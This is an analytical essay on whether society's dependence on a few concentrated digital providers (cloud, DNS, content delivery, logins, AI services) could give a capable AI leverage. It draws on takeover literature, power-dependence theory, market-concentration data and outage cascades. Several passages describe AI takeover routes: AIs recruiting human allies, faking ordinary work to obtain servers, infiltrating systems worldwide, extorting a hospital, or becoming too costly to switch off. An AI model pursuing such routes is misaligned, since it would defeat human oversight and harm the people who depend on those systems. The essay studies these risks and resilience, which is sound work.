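# Whether human dependence on automated systems creates a vulnerability that a capable AI could exploit

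## The argument and the steps it needs

Dependence on automated systems means needing software, connected machines or AI services for something that matters, with no adequate substitute available in time. Hospitals use such systems to prescribe drugs, banks to move money and water companies to run pumps, and many of these organisations buy from the same few providers. Some writers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, argue that a capable AI could exploit this dependence. If it gained control of systems that people need, it could disrupt them, threaten to disrupt them, or become so useful that nobody would accept the consequences of switching it off. In each case it would have leverage, the ability to change what others do by controlling something they need.

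The argument depends on three separate claims: that modern society cannot function without computers, that an AI could take control of them, and that people would give in if it did. Someone may accept the first and still doubt either of the others.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Essential functions, such as medical care, payments and water supply, depend on automated systems.
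2. Many people depend on the same few systems, so one actor can affect a great number of them at once.
3. A capable AI could gain control of such systems, either through permissions that people give it for its work or by breaking in.
4. Control yields leverage, because the AI can threaten to disrupt what people need or because removing the AI would cost too much.
5. People could not put substitutes in place in time.

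A local version of the argument doesn't need premise 2, because an AI in control of one hospital's computers could put pressure on that hospital. Pressure on a whole society requires all five premises. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a route from AI to catastrophe does not automatically support the entire route. That warning matters here because the evidence for the five premises comes from such different sources.

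Market shares show how many organisations use the same suppliers, which bears on premises 1 and 2. Outage records show what stops when a shared supplier fails and how long recovery takes, so they also bear on premise 5. Evidence on premise 3 comes from security evaluations of AI systems, incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions, and the design of industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and power switches. An AI may not need to break in, because people may hand over control willingly, as *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts. Bargaining models and the cost of removing systems already in use bear on premise 4, as does anything an AI still needs from people, since that gives people leverage over it. Drills, manual procedures and a variety of suppliers bear on premise 5.

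### Earlier versions of the argument

The worry is older than electronic computers. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), a worldwide Machine supplies people living in cells with air, light, food and conversation. Almost nobody objects when the Central Committee abolishes respirators, which people need to visit the surface. Each worker masters one part of the Machine, and no one understands the whole. When the beds fail to appear one night, people who complain learn that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. People in Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station works, although the station is in France. The story includes dependence, concentration and the loss of fallbacks, but no adversary. Its characters suspect that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, when in fact it is decaying.

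The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added the problem of speed. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has a working off switch but doesn't know in time that he should use it.

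*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage arguing that people might become too dependent on machines to switch them off. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage, and Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, found it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In the passage, people gradually let machines make more decisions because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

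Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, adds an adversary to the argument. Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity, and most of his case concerns how many of them there could be. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the same computers could run about 300 million copies for a year. He considered the objection that people could unplug the servers, and answered that AIs working throughout the economy would find ways to secure servers of their own, for example by recruiting human allies or by faking ordinary work on a company's machines. They might then infiltrate computer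 systems worldwide and disable or control most other people's equipment.

Dependence helps the AIs in this story, but Karnofsky's conclusion could be right even if premises 1 and 2 were false. He thought a world that deployed few AIs would be in many ways more dangerous, since a single AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. The argument from dependence also does not require hundreds of millions of copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but expresses doubt that economies could manage so many new workers within a year and that the conclusion needs them.

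*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process with no abrupt takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, voting and consumer choice lose influence over the systems society depends on. This could happen through many small substitutions, without any AI making a threat.

### Dependence, defined through power

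The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relation between two actors, and he derived it from need. B's dependence on A rises with how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls as those goals become available to B elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. Emerson set the two equal:

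**Pab = Dba**

In Emerson's equation, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. A substitute that B could obtain only at ruinous expense barely reduces that dependence. Emerson treated it as an empirical question how the two variables behind dependence combine, namely how much B wants what A controls and how easily B can get it elsewhere. His equation therefore shows whether power rises or falls, but it can't be used to calculate how much a hospital, for example, would concede.

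On this account, A has power over B even before using it, and the power becomes visible only when A demands something B does not want to do. The demand can be unrelated to what B depends on A for. In Emerson's example, one person can draw another into crime because the other depends on them for love and respect. By the same logic, whoever controlled a hospital's prescriptions could demand something unrelated to medicine, such as money, data or permission to keep running.

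B also has power over A, equal to A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). Emerson called the difference, Pab minus Pba, the power advantage. A's advantage shrinks if B comes to care less about what A controls, if B finds other sources, if A comes to care more about something B provides, or if A loses its own other sources. A hospital can hardly stop caring whether patients get their medicines, so the remaining options are to keep substitutes ready and to keep the AI in need of things that people supply.

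Emerson distinguished these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party alters its values so that giving in hurts less, but the imbalance remains. Forster's characters do this when a sighing noise spoils their music. They complain, then get used to it, and eventually his heroine hears it as part of the melody.

Emerson's theory does not carry over directly to machines, because its actors are persons or groups, and software that makes no choices is neither. A hospital that needs its prescribing software depends, in his sense, on the company that runs it. The hospital would depend on an AI only if the AI came to determine whether the software worked. Proof that society cannot do without its computers would therefore not settle premise 3, which concerns the AI's route to control.

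Use and reliance are weaker conditions than dependence. An organisation uses a system when its staff work with it. It relies on the system once it has made arrangements that assume the system will run, perhaps by cutting posts or throwing out the paper forms. It depends on the system only if losing it would stop something important before an adequate substitute arrived. This definition adds a time limit to Emerson's account, which considers alternatives but not how soon they are available.

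Under this definition, premise 1 already contains part of premise 5, since a function with a good substitute available does not depend on the system. Keeping the two separate is still practical, because sales figures and contracts can show use, and sometimes reliance, but only a drill or a real failure can show whether the substitute works. A statistic on how many firms buy a cloud service therefore does not by itself prove premise 1.

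The distinction also helps with an objection in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. That page sets out a related argument, in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people give them most decisions, and humans lose control of the future. The objection is that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. This is a fair observation, and Emerson's theory would predict it for software that makes no demands and that its owner can replace. It is less reassuring about an AI that makes demands or that its owner cannot replace in time.

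### A hospital group without its systems

A hypothetical group of hospitals uses a cloud service for email and login, an electronic prescribing system, and an AI triage tool that ranks arriving patients by urgency. The entries below are plausible guesses that a real hospital could check by rehearsal.

| Time without it | Cloud email and login | Electronic prescribing | AI triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
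| An hour | Staff who have already logged in carry on; the others telephone and wait | Doctors postpone routine prescriptions and write urgent ones by hand | Nurses rank patients themselves |
| A day | Referrals go by telephone; staff on new shifts cannot open records | Wards use paper charts, if they have blank ones and a recent list of each patient's medicines; errors become more likely | Queues grow if the group has cut its triage staff |
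| A month | The group can move to another provider, but has to rebuild every account | Paper becomes the routine and the group cancels some planned operations | The group retrains or hires nurses, or buys another tool |

Email is probably the least important of these services during an outage of an hour, but if staff need the same login to open the prescribing system and the triage tool, losing that login means losing all three. An inventory that listed the systems separately would not show this shared dependence.

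Harm accumulates the longer an outage lasts, but substitutes that were impossible in the first hour become available by the end of the month. The worst period may fall in between, after the stopgaps have run out and before the replacements arrive. A threat to cut off prescribing for an hour would carry little weight, but a threat to do so for a week might carry a great deal, unless the paper charts work.

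Of the three systems, the hospital could most easily do without the triage tool, provided the nurses have kept their skill. The tool is also the only AI among them, so the hospital initially depends least on the system the argument is about. That would change if the group let the tool order tests or issue prescriptions (granted access, in the sense of premise 3), or if the tool or another AI broke into the login service. If hundreds of hospitals had bought the same products, premise 2 would hold as well. The managers would then have to decide whether to meet a demand or work from paper charts, and premises 4 and 5 are about that decision.

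### Accident, misuse and a misaligned AI

A hospital system could go down because a supplier sent out a faulty update, because criminals used an AI to break in and demand a ransom, or because a misaligned AI shut it down for its own purposes. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Staff on the ward would see the same blank screen in each case. Karnofsky complained that people who hear of danger from AI instinctively picture human misuse and find the idea of an AI acting for itself comical. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment from harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, and note that these four need not have the same causes or call for the same safeguards.

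Evidence about one cause applies only partly to the others. An accidental outage can show that many organisations depended on one supplier and that their substitutes failed, which is good evidence for premises 1, 2 and 5. It is not evidence of leverage, because nobody demanded anything. Extortion by criminals does show that control over a system can be used as leverage. But criminals usually want money and can be arrested, whereas a misaligned AI might want something that no payment would satisfy. If criminals break in with the help of an AI, that shows the AI has some of the skill that premise 3 requires, but not that it would choose the target and press the demand without them.

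### Ability and motive

The five premises concern what an AI could do. Whether any AI would seek leverage is a separate question, and the literature usually treats it as one. Karnofsky explicitly set it aside. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire power, and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. He summarises the usual case for this assumption as follows: some systems will choose actions because they promote a goal, and power is useful for almost any goal, so such systems can be expected to pursue it. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that control over resources might help a system achieve other ends, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek it.

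Bales also distinguishes the power to do things oneself from power over others, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Leverage is the second kind. An AI that destroyed a hospital's prescribing system would greatly reduce what doctors can do, but it would gain power over the managers only if they believed that giving in would restore the system or prevent another attack. The ability to cause damage is therefore not enough to satisfy premise 4. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and he calls the case for expecting such systems speculative.

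An AI's ability to take over can affect its motive to try. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* describes the worrying case as an AI that rationally chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead towards takeover, and such an AI must see at least some realistic chance of success. If a hospital has working paper charts, that chance is lower and the AI has less reason to try. The harm from removing an AI, however, does not depend on the AI having a motive. If patients would die without the triage tool, the managers have a reason to leave it running even if it has no goals.

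## How much of society runs on a few platforms

According to premise 2, many people depend on the same few systems. Part of this is easy to check, because analysts track what customers spend and researchers can often see from outside which companies serve a website. The results vary widely by type of service, and they mostly measure use rather than dependence.

### Cloud computing and how to measure concentration

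Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and software over the internet. Customers spent $167.7 billion on these services in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the analyst firm Synergy in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Together they had 61 per cent, slightly below the 63 per cent that TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* (2025) gave for a year earlier, when Amazon had 29 per cent.

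The leading web hosting companies' combined share does not show how unevenly they divide it. *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025) compares Azerbaijan with Hong Kong. In both places, the top five companies host 59 per cent of the most popular websites. The largest company hosts 42 per cent in Azerbaijan and 33 per cent in Hong Kong, while the second largest hosts 5 and 12 per cent respectively. The failure of the largest company would therefore do more damage in Azerbaijan.

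The Herfindahl-Hirschman index deals with this by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares, so that large suppliers count for much more than small ones. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal sellers scores 100. For the three largest cloud companies the sum is:

**26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293**

The next five companies add only 49 points to the score. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives Oracle and Alibaba 4 per cent each, SpaceX's AI business 3 per cent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2 per cent each. A dozen companies with about 1 per cent each add another 12 points, bringing the total to roughly 1,350. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, here between seven and eight.

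The cloud market's score of 1,350 makes it moderately concentrated under the US Justice Department thresholds that Habib and colleagues cite, which are 1,000 for moderate concentration and 1,800 for high concentration. It would count as competitive under the older thresholds of 1,500 and 2,500 in the Internet Society's *About the Market Concentration Data*.

The definition of the market makes an even bigger difference. TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026) reports that Omdia, another analyst firm, gave Amazon 32 per cent, Microsoft 22 per cent and Google 12 per cent at the end of 2025. Those three shares alone score 1,652. Gartner put Amazon at about 37 per cent, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). That share squared is 1,369, which is higher than the score for the whole market on Synergy's figures.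 Even within Synergy's data for early 2026, the top three's share depends on the definition. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) gives them 63 per cent of the total but 67 per cent of public cloud services, which exclude private clouds that providers host for single customers.

None of these figures is a share of all computing. TechTarget reports an estimate by Omdia's chief analyst that the cloud ran 36 per cent of workloads in 2025, the same proportion as organisations ran on their own premises. If cloud workloads divide between providers roughly as spending does (a crude assumption), the three companies together run a bit less than a quarter of the world's computing.

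The index is also less well suited to outages and attacks because it comes from competition law, where the worry is that sellers can raise prices. The Internet Society gives the example of a market with five companies at 16 per cent each and 95 tiny ones. It scores 1,286 and counts as competitive, although five companies hold 80 per cent of it. If one of these five failed, 16 per cent of the market would stop, and an attacker would have to control four of them to stop most of it. For cloud spending, on Synergy's figures, 26 per cent would stop if the largest company failed, and an attacker would have to control the three largest to stop most of the market.

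### Names, copies and certificates

A website also needs services that its visitors never see. One is the domain-name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into the numerical address that computers use. A visitor's device sends the name to a resolver, which gets the address from an authoritative server, the machine that holds the records for that name.

APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, published measurements of both steps. For *Centrality in the Internet's names* (2026), researchers placed online advertisements with a small script that made each viewer's device look up a unique name. They identified the viewer's resolver by checking which one then contacted their servers. About 65 per cent of users had a resolver run by their internet provider, and 14 per cent used Google's public one. The researchers saw no worrying concentration in this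 step worldwide, though public resolvers dominate in some African countries.

For authoritative servers, the study took one day of queries that users sent to Cloudflare's public resolver in May 2026 and traced each name to the network that answers for it. Ten operators, all American, answered for 67 per cent of queries, compared with 76 per cent for the ten largest in 2022. Over the same period, Amazon's share fell from 35.6 to 17.7 per cent and the concentration index fell from about 1,500 to about 700. The sample covers one day on one resolver and may lean towards business users, but it is evidence against the common assumption that every part of the internet is becoming more concentrated.

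Content delivery, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Content delivery networks keep copies of web pages close to users and shield websites from floods of malicious traffic. *How Consolidation is Eroding Internet Resilience* (Phokeer, 2025) reports that the concentration index for the 10,000 most visited websites rose from 2,448 in June 2021 to 3,410 in late 2025. Customers also have fewer providers to choose from. Between 2023 and 2026, Edgio went bankrupt, StackPath closed and Lumen left the business, according to Streaming Media Blog's *An Update on the Latest CDN Industry Trends, Challenges and Market Sizing* (2026).

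Certificates are the third hidden service. A certificate authority vouches to a visitor's browser that a website is what it claims to be. Akiwate, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web*, an earlier version of the study by Habib and colleagues, took the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries, about 588,000 domains in all. In May 2023 they looked up which company delivered each site, which answered for its name and which had issued its certificate. They then scored each country by its distance from an imaginary web in which every site has its own provider:

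**S = Σ(aᵢ / C)² − 1/C**

Here aᵢ is the number of sites that use provider i, and C is the total number of sites. With 10,000 sites, the last term is tiny, so the score nearly equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers found only 45 certificate authorities in use, and seven of them covered 98 per cent of sites. Hosting concentration varied much more between countries, with the United States at the median. Cloudflare was the largest host in every country except Japan, but it served 60 per cent of popular sites in Thailand, while no host in Iran had more than 14 per cent. The method identifies only the company that delivers a page to the visitor, so the hosting figures include content delivery networks and miss any hosts behind them.

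| Service | What the figure counts | Index (0 to 10,000) | Equal-sized companies with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | about 1,350 | 7 |
| Website hosting, United States | 10,000 popular sites, 2023 | 1,358 | 7 |
| Authoritative DNS | One day of queries, May 2026 | about 700 | 14 |
| Content delivery | 10,000 most visited sites, late 2025 | 3,410 | 3 |
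| Certificates | Average of 150 countries, 2023 | about 2,000 | 5 |

The rows measure different things, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between DNS and content delivery is probably too large to come from differences in method alone.

A country can also spread its hosting across many companies and still depend on one other country. Akiwate and colleagues found that Turkmenistan had the second least concentrated hosting of the 150 countries, yet Russian companies hosted a third of its popular sites and domestic companies only 4 per cent. American companies had the largest share of hosting in all but five countries. A government could put pressure on companies based in the same country through a single legal system, however many companies there were.

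### Suppliers behind suppliers

Market shares count a company's direct customers, but other organisations depend on it indirectly, through their own suppliers. A dependency graph includes both groups. Each organisation is a point, with an arrow to every other organisation it needs. A company's direct customers are linked to it by a single arrow, and its indirect dependants by a chain of two or more.

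Suppose a small DNS company serves 200 hospitals and a login service that 3,000 other hospitals use. A survey of market shares would count 201 customers. If the login service has no second DNS supplier, the dependency graph would show 3,200 hospitals relying on the DNS company, and 3,000 of them may never have heard of it.

Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) built a graph of this kind for the 100,000 most popular websites, with snapshots from 2016 and 2020. They found that 89 per cent of the sites critically depended on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or certificates, meaning that the company's failure could make the site unavailable. Indirect dependence multiplied the reach of some suppliers by up to 25. They estimated that if the top three companies in one of these services all went down, 50 to 70 per cent of the sites would become unavailable.

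That last figure assumes that three competing companies fail together, which a single accident would rarely cause, although an adversary might try to. Certificate failures also take effect more slowly than DNS failures, because a certificate that has already been issued stays valid until it expires. A site may therefore keep working for weeks unless browsers require a check with the issuing authority. The data are also six years old, and Amazon's share of DNS queries has halved since 2022, so the method is now more useful than the numbers.

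Attackers could also use such a graph. *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018), an earlier study of the same dependencies, notes that attackers could use its findings to pick the targets where an attack would have the greatest impact. It recommends that websites trace their indirect suppliers and build in redundancy. Phokeer writes that many organisations do not know all their dependencies, and a website with several suppliers may still rely on one company that all of them use.

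The graphs are incomplete because outsiders can see which company answers a request but not what that company runs on internally. In *A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure* (2025), Wang, MacMillan and colleagues concede that they could not tell which of a cloud provider's data centres a website needs. Two sites with the same provider may share every machine or none. The researchers found that five companies host the front pages of 60 per cent of the top 10,000 websites. They also claim that Amazon and Cloudflare each serve over 30 per cent of popular domains, but this is harder to accept for DNS, where they count about 2,500 of the top 10,000 for Amazon and about 1,300 for Cloudflare.

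### Office software, logins and security tools

Outsiders have less data on the platforms that organisations use internally. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that it had more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to Microsoft 365, its package of email, documents and meetings. Subscribers sign in through Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, and many employers use the same login for software from other companies. Many organisations therefore have the same dependence as the hypothetical hospital group that lost its prescribing system along with its login.

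The subscription figure measures how widely the service is used, not how much its users depend on it. A fault or an intruder in the shared login system could in principle affect a very large number of employers, including many that use other companies for everything else.

Endpoint security software watches individual computers for signs of attack. It needs deep access to each machine, and its makers update it often. *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 disabled an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices. Microsoft put this at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but even a share that small can matter a great deal, because it included machines at airlines, hospitals and financial firms.

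### AI services and the clouds they run on

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. A firm counts as a user if it has recently used AI in any part of its business, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that screens payments with AI.

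Hospitals have gone further in adopting AI. In a US government survey, 71 per cent reported using predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024. Such tools estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. That is an essential function, whereas the general figures for firms don't show whether AI is used for essential work. Most hospitals presumably still have nurses who can judge a patient's condition without AI, but adoption surveys rarely ask whether a hospital has cut the staff who did the work before.

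The supply of AI models looks more concentrated than the supply of cloud computing. Late in 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give a score of 2,770 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, equivalent to fewer than four equal companies. The estimate deserves some suspicion because Menlo owns part of Anthropic. The shares have also moved fast, which suggests that many customers can still switch.

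Most of these models run on the clouds described above. Google runs its models in its own data centres. In late 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider and also signed large contracts with Google and Microsoft. A hospital that buys its triage tool from one company and its email from another may therefore have both running in the same data centre.

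AI now accounts for about a third of the cloud market, TelecomTV reports. Spending on generative AI services in the cloud was growing by 165 per cent a year in mid-2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). This growth has brought in new suppliers. Specialised AI clouds such as CoreWeave had 5 per cent of the whole market in early 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, Computer Weekly reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic now rank as cloud sellers. So AI has so far slightly weakened the top three providers' dominance, but it has also given their customers another reason to depend on them.

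AI agents add another layer of dependence, because they get their tools from outside servers through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, to those servers. It also describes a trade-off, since requiring a login protects a server better but prevents outsiders from examining it closely. If agents come to do much of an organisation's work, the companies that host these servers could matter as much as DNS providers do today, and they may be harder to map.

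### When a large share amounts to dependence

A company with half a market has little hold over customers who can leave in an afternoon. Commuri, in an essay for a student prize at Cambridge, builds this into a formula for governments:

**Exposure = D × C × L**

The score multiplies three factors, each between 0 and 1. D is the proportion of a government's essential functions that run on commercial clouds, C is its largest provider's share, and L is lock-in, the degree to which the government could not switch. For Denmark he estimates 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.85, or 0.38, the highest of his six countries. If Denmark had a well-tested way to switch and its lock-in fell to 0.2, its score would drop to 0.09, in his lowest category, even if it kept the same providers. The inputs are rough estimates and nothing proves that the factors should be multiplied, so the ranking of countries should not be taken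 seriously. The formula is still useful because it includes the difficulty of switching, which market shares leave out. But it doesn't specify how quickly a government must be able to switch. Most people would not call a government locked in if it could change provider in six months, yet it may depend completely on that provider for the next week.

When the large American certificate authority DigiCert mostly withdrew from Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian websites switched to Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign, Akiwate and colleagues report. DigiCert's large share of certificates had therefore not given it a decisive hold over them. Russia also set up a state authority, which failed because the major browsers never accepted its certificates. Websites could change authorities, but only to one that the few major browser makers accepted. A table of certificate shares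 does not show the browser makers' power, even though one of them, Google, also issues certificates.

A supplier can also have a tiny share and no substitute. Verisign, which runs the registry for .com, had 1.1 per cent of the queries in APNIC's sample. Yet resolvers rely on the registry's records to find the server that answers for each .com name, and 77 per cent of the most popular sites in the United States have such names. Their owners can switch hosts, but they can't move a .com name to another registry. A long failure of the registry would be very serious, though a short one would be survivable because resolvers keep copies of the records for up to about two days.

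For premise 2, whether sites have a backup provider therefore matters more than which companies lead the market. Wang and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of top domains each rely on only one organisation for DNS. These sites may be able to add a second provider quickly, but doing so during an outage may require the systems that have stopped.

### The case for large providers

Customers have good reasons for choosing the largest companies. A big provider can employ security specialists around the clock, keep spare data centres and absorb attacks that would overwhelm a hospital's own server room. Phokeer criticises consolidation but grants that large networks bring enormous benefits in performance and security, and doesn't want anyone to abandon them. Size can also improve the service directly. A DNS resolver with many users has often already looked up the name a user requests, so it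 can answer at once.

The case for concentration is even stronger for certificates. Every authority that browsers trust can issue certificates for websites, so each additional one gives intruders another place to obtain a false certificate. Akiwate and colleagues point out that having few authorities gives attackers fewer targets. Habib and colleagues add that people might even want this service to be more concentrated than hosting.

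Suppose a hundred hospitals each run their own server, which fails for 20 hours a year at random times. If they all move to one provider that fails for 4 hours a year, their combined downtime falls from 2,000 hours to 400, and every hospital is much better off. But when a hospital's own server fails, there are almost always at least 98 others that can take its ambulances, whereas an outage at the shared provider affects all hundred at once. No individual hospital has much reason to consider that risk when it chooses a supplier.

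Commuri argues that concentration makes outages worse. Between 2020 and 2025, the three largest providers' share of the cloud market rose from about 58 to 63 per cent, while annual hours of significant outages rose from about 80 to over 150. He calls the link structural, but the fact that both figures rose over five years is weak evidence for this, because cloud use also grew enormously, so there was more to break and more people to notice. Phokeer has a better argument, based on design rather than size. Large providers often combine DNS, content delivery and protection against attacks in a single product, so a mistake in one part can spread to the others, whereas separate suppliers would have contained it.

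Relying on a few providers also gives them power over others through their choice of whom to serve, which is a concern even if their service never fails. Wang and colleagues cite Kiwi Farms, a web forum that came to depend on a few infrastructure companies' willingness to keep it online. Those companies had to consider legal advice, their customers and their public reputation when making their decisions. Anyone who took over their systems could refuse service without those restraints.

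A hundred small operators may not be safer than one large provider against a capable AI intruder. The large provider is harder to break into, but a single successful break-in affects everyone who relies on it. The small operators have to be broken into one at a time, unless they all run the same software with the same unrepaired flaw. Then one method of attack may work on most of them, and separate ownership offers much less protection than one would expect from market shares.

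## How one failure spreads, and what recent outages showed

A supplier's market share puts a rough upper limit on how many direct customers its failure could affect. The actual damage depends on how the fault spreads to other systems and whether the tools for repairing it still work.

### How a fault travels

In the simplest case, a service stops because something it needs has stopped. On 16 November 2026, a software bug slowed transaction processing at JPMorgan Chase. Some customers of other American banks also waited for payments, because the transfer service Zelle connects accounts at many banks (UA.News, 2026). U.S. Bank said the bug had not directly affected its systems but that transactions involving another institution could be late (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026).

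Overload can spread a failure to machines that were working. Suppose a service has 100 servers that can each handle 100 requests a second, and users send 8,000 requests a second, or 80 per server. If 14 servers go offline, the software that distributes the traffic sends the other 86 about 93 requests each, and users notice nothing. If another seven fail, the remaining 79 receive about 101 each, which is more than they can handle. As each overloaded server fails, the software moves its requests to the others and overloads them further, until none are left.

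A backup doesn't help if the same event disables it. In September 2025, a ground stop held flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* reports that American Airlines said the trouble began with two cut fibre-optic cables, one on the main data path and one on the backup path. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, said its contractor L3Harris had not made sure the backups worked.

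Repair tools can depend on the component that has failed. Pfister's *Analyse* describes a Microsoft outage in January 2023 that began when engineers changed an address on one router. The command sent messages to every router in Microsoft's wide-area network, and the routers could not forward traffic properly while they recalculated their routes. The last network component recovered at 10:35, German time. But the failure had stopped the automatic systems that find faulty equipment and take it out of service, so the network kept losing some data until 13:43, and staff had to restart many routers by hand. In November 2026, the business software company Workday had an outage that began in its disaster-recovery environment, which is meant to restore service when other systems fail.

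Engineers may also lose time looking for the fault in the wrong place. In February 2026, a cleanup program at Cloudflare treated an empty value as an instruction to delete everything, and withdrew about 1,100 of the routes by which traffic reaches customers' networks. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an analysis by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes, which found that affected customers and service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source.

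### The arithmetic of common failure

Suppose each of ten hospitals has its own computer system, which fails on 1 per cent of days, and the failures are independent, so that one makes another no more likely. The probability that all ten fail on a given day is:

**0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰**

If ten hospitals use separate providers that each fail independently on 1 per cent of days, all ten will lose service on the same day about once in 20 million times the age of the universe. If they share one provider with the same failure rate, all ten will lose service together three to four days a year.

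A single hospital faces the same risk under either arrangement, because its system is down on 1 per cent of days in both. With separate systems, at least one of the ten systems is down on 9.6 per cent of days, but two or more are down together on only 0.4 per cent.

The figure of 10⁻²⁰ is too low because real failures are never fully independent. A storm, a power cut or a flaw in a common operating system could stop all ten hospitals. If that happened on one day in 10,000, the probability of losing all ten would be about 10⁻⁴. The shared provider would then still be about a hundred times as likely as the separate systems to cause a total failure, compared with 10¹⁸ times in the idealised case.

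A backup can lose most of the protection it appears to give if even a small share of failures hit both it and the main system. Two data lines that each fail on 1 per cent of days should both be down on 0.01 per cent of days if their failures are independent. If one in ten of each line's failures has a cause that hits both, such as a digger cutting through a shared trench, both are down on about 0.1 per cent of days.

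### Networks that need each other

Two systems can also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in final form in 2010) models what happens to two such networks when some of their parts fail.

In their model, each node in one network is paired with a node in the other, and each depends on its partner. The researchers remove some nodes at random. A node then fails if its partner has failed, or if it loses its connection to the largest cluster of working nodes in its own network. Failures in one network cause failures in the other, which cause more in the first, until no more nodes fail or none are left.

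What matters is the fraction of nodes, p, that must survive the initial damage for a large working cluster to remain. In randomly connected networks it depends on k, the average number of links per node:

**One network: p = 1/k**

**Two interdependent networks: p = 2.4554/k**

With four links per node, a single network keeps a large cluster until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The entries below come from solving Buldyrev and colleagues' equations for this case.

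| Nodes removed at random | Nodes still working in a single network | Nodes still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | none |

With 20 per cent of the nodes gone, the pair looks almost as sturdy as the single network. About 31 per cent of the pair's nodes still work just before the threshold, and none work just beyond it. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), the main effect of interdependence is that a coupled pair can collapse abruptly, whereas an isolated network breaks up gradually.

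Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failure. In the model's coupled networks, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node does. As a result, for the same average number of links, coupled networks with a more uneven distribution of links collapse sooner.

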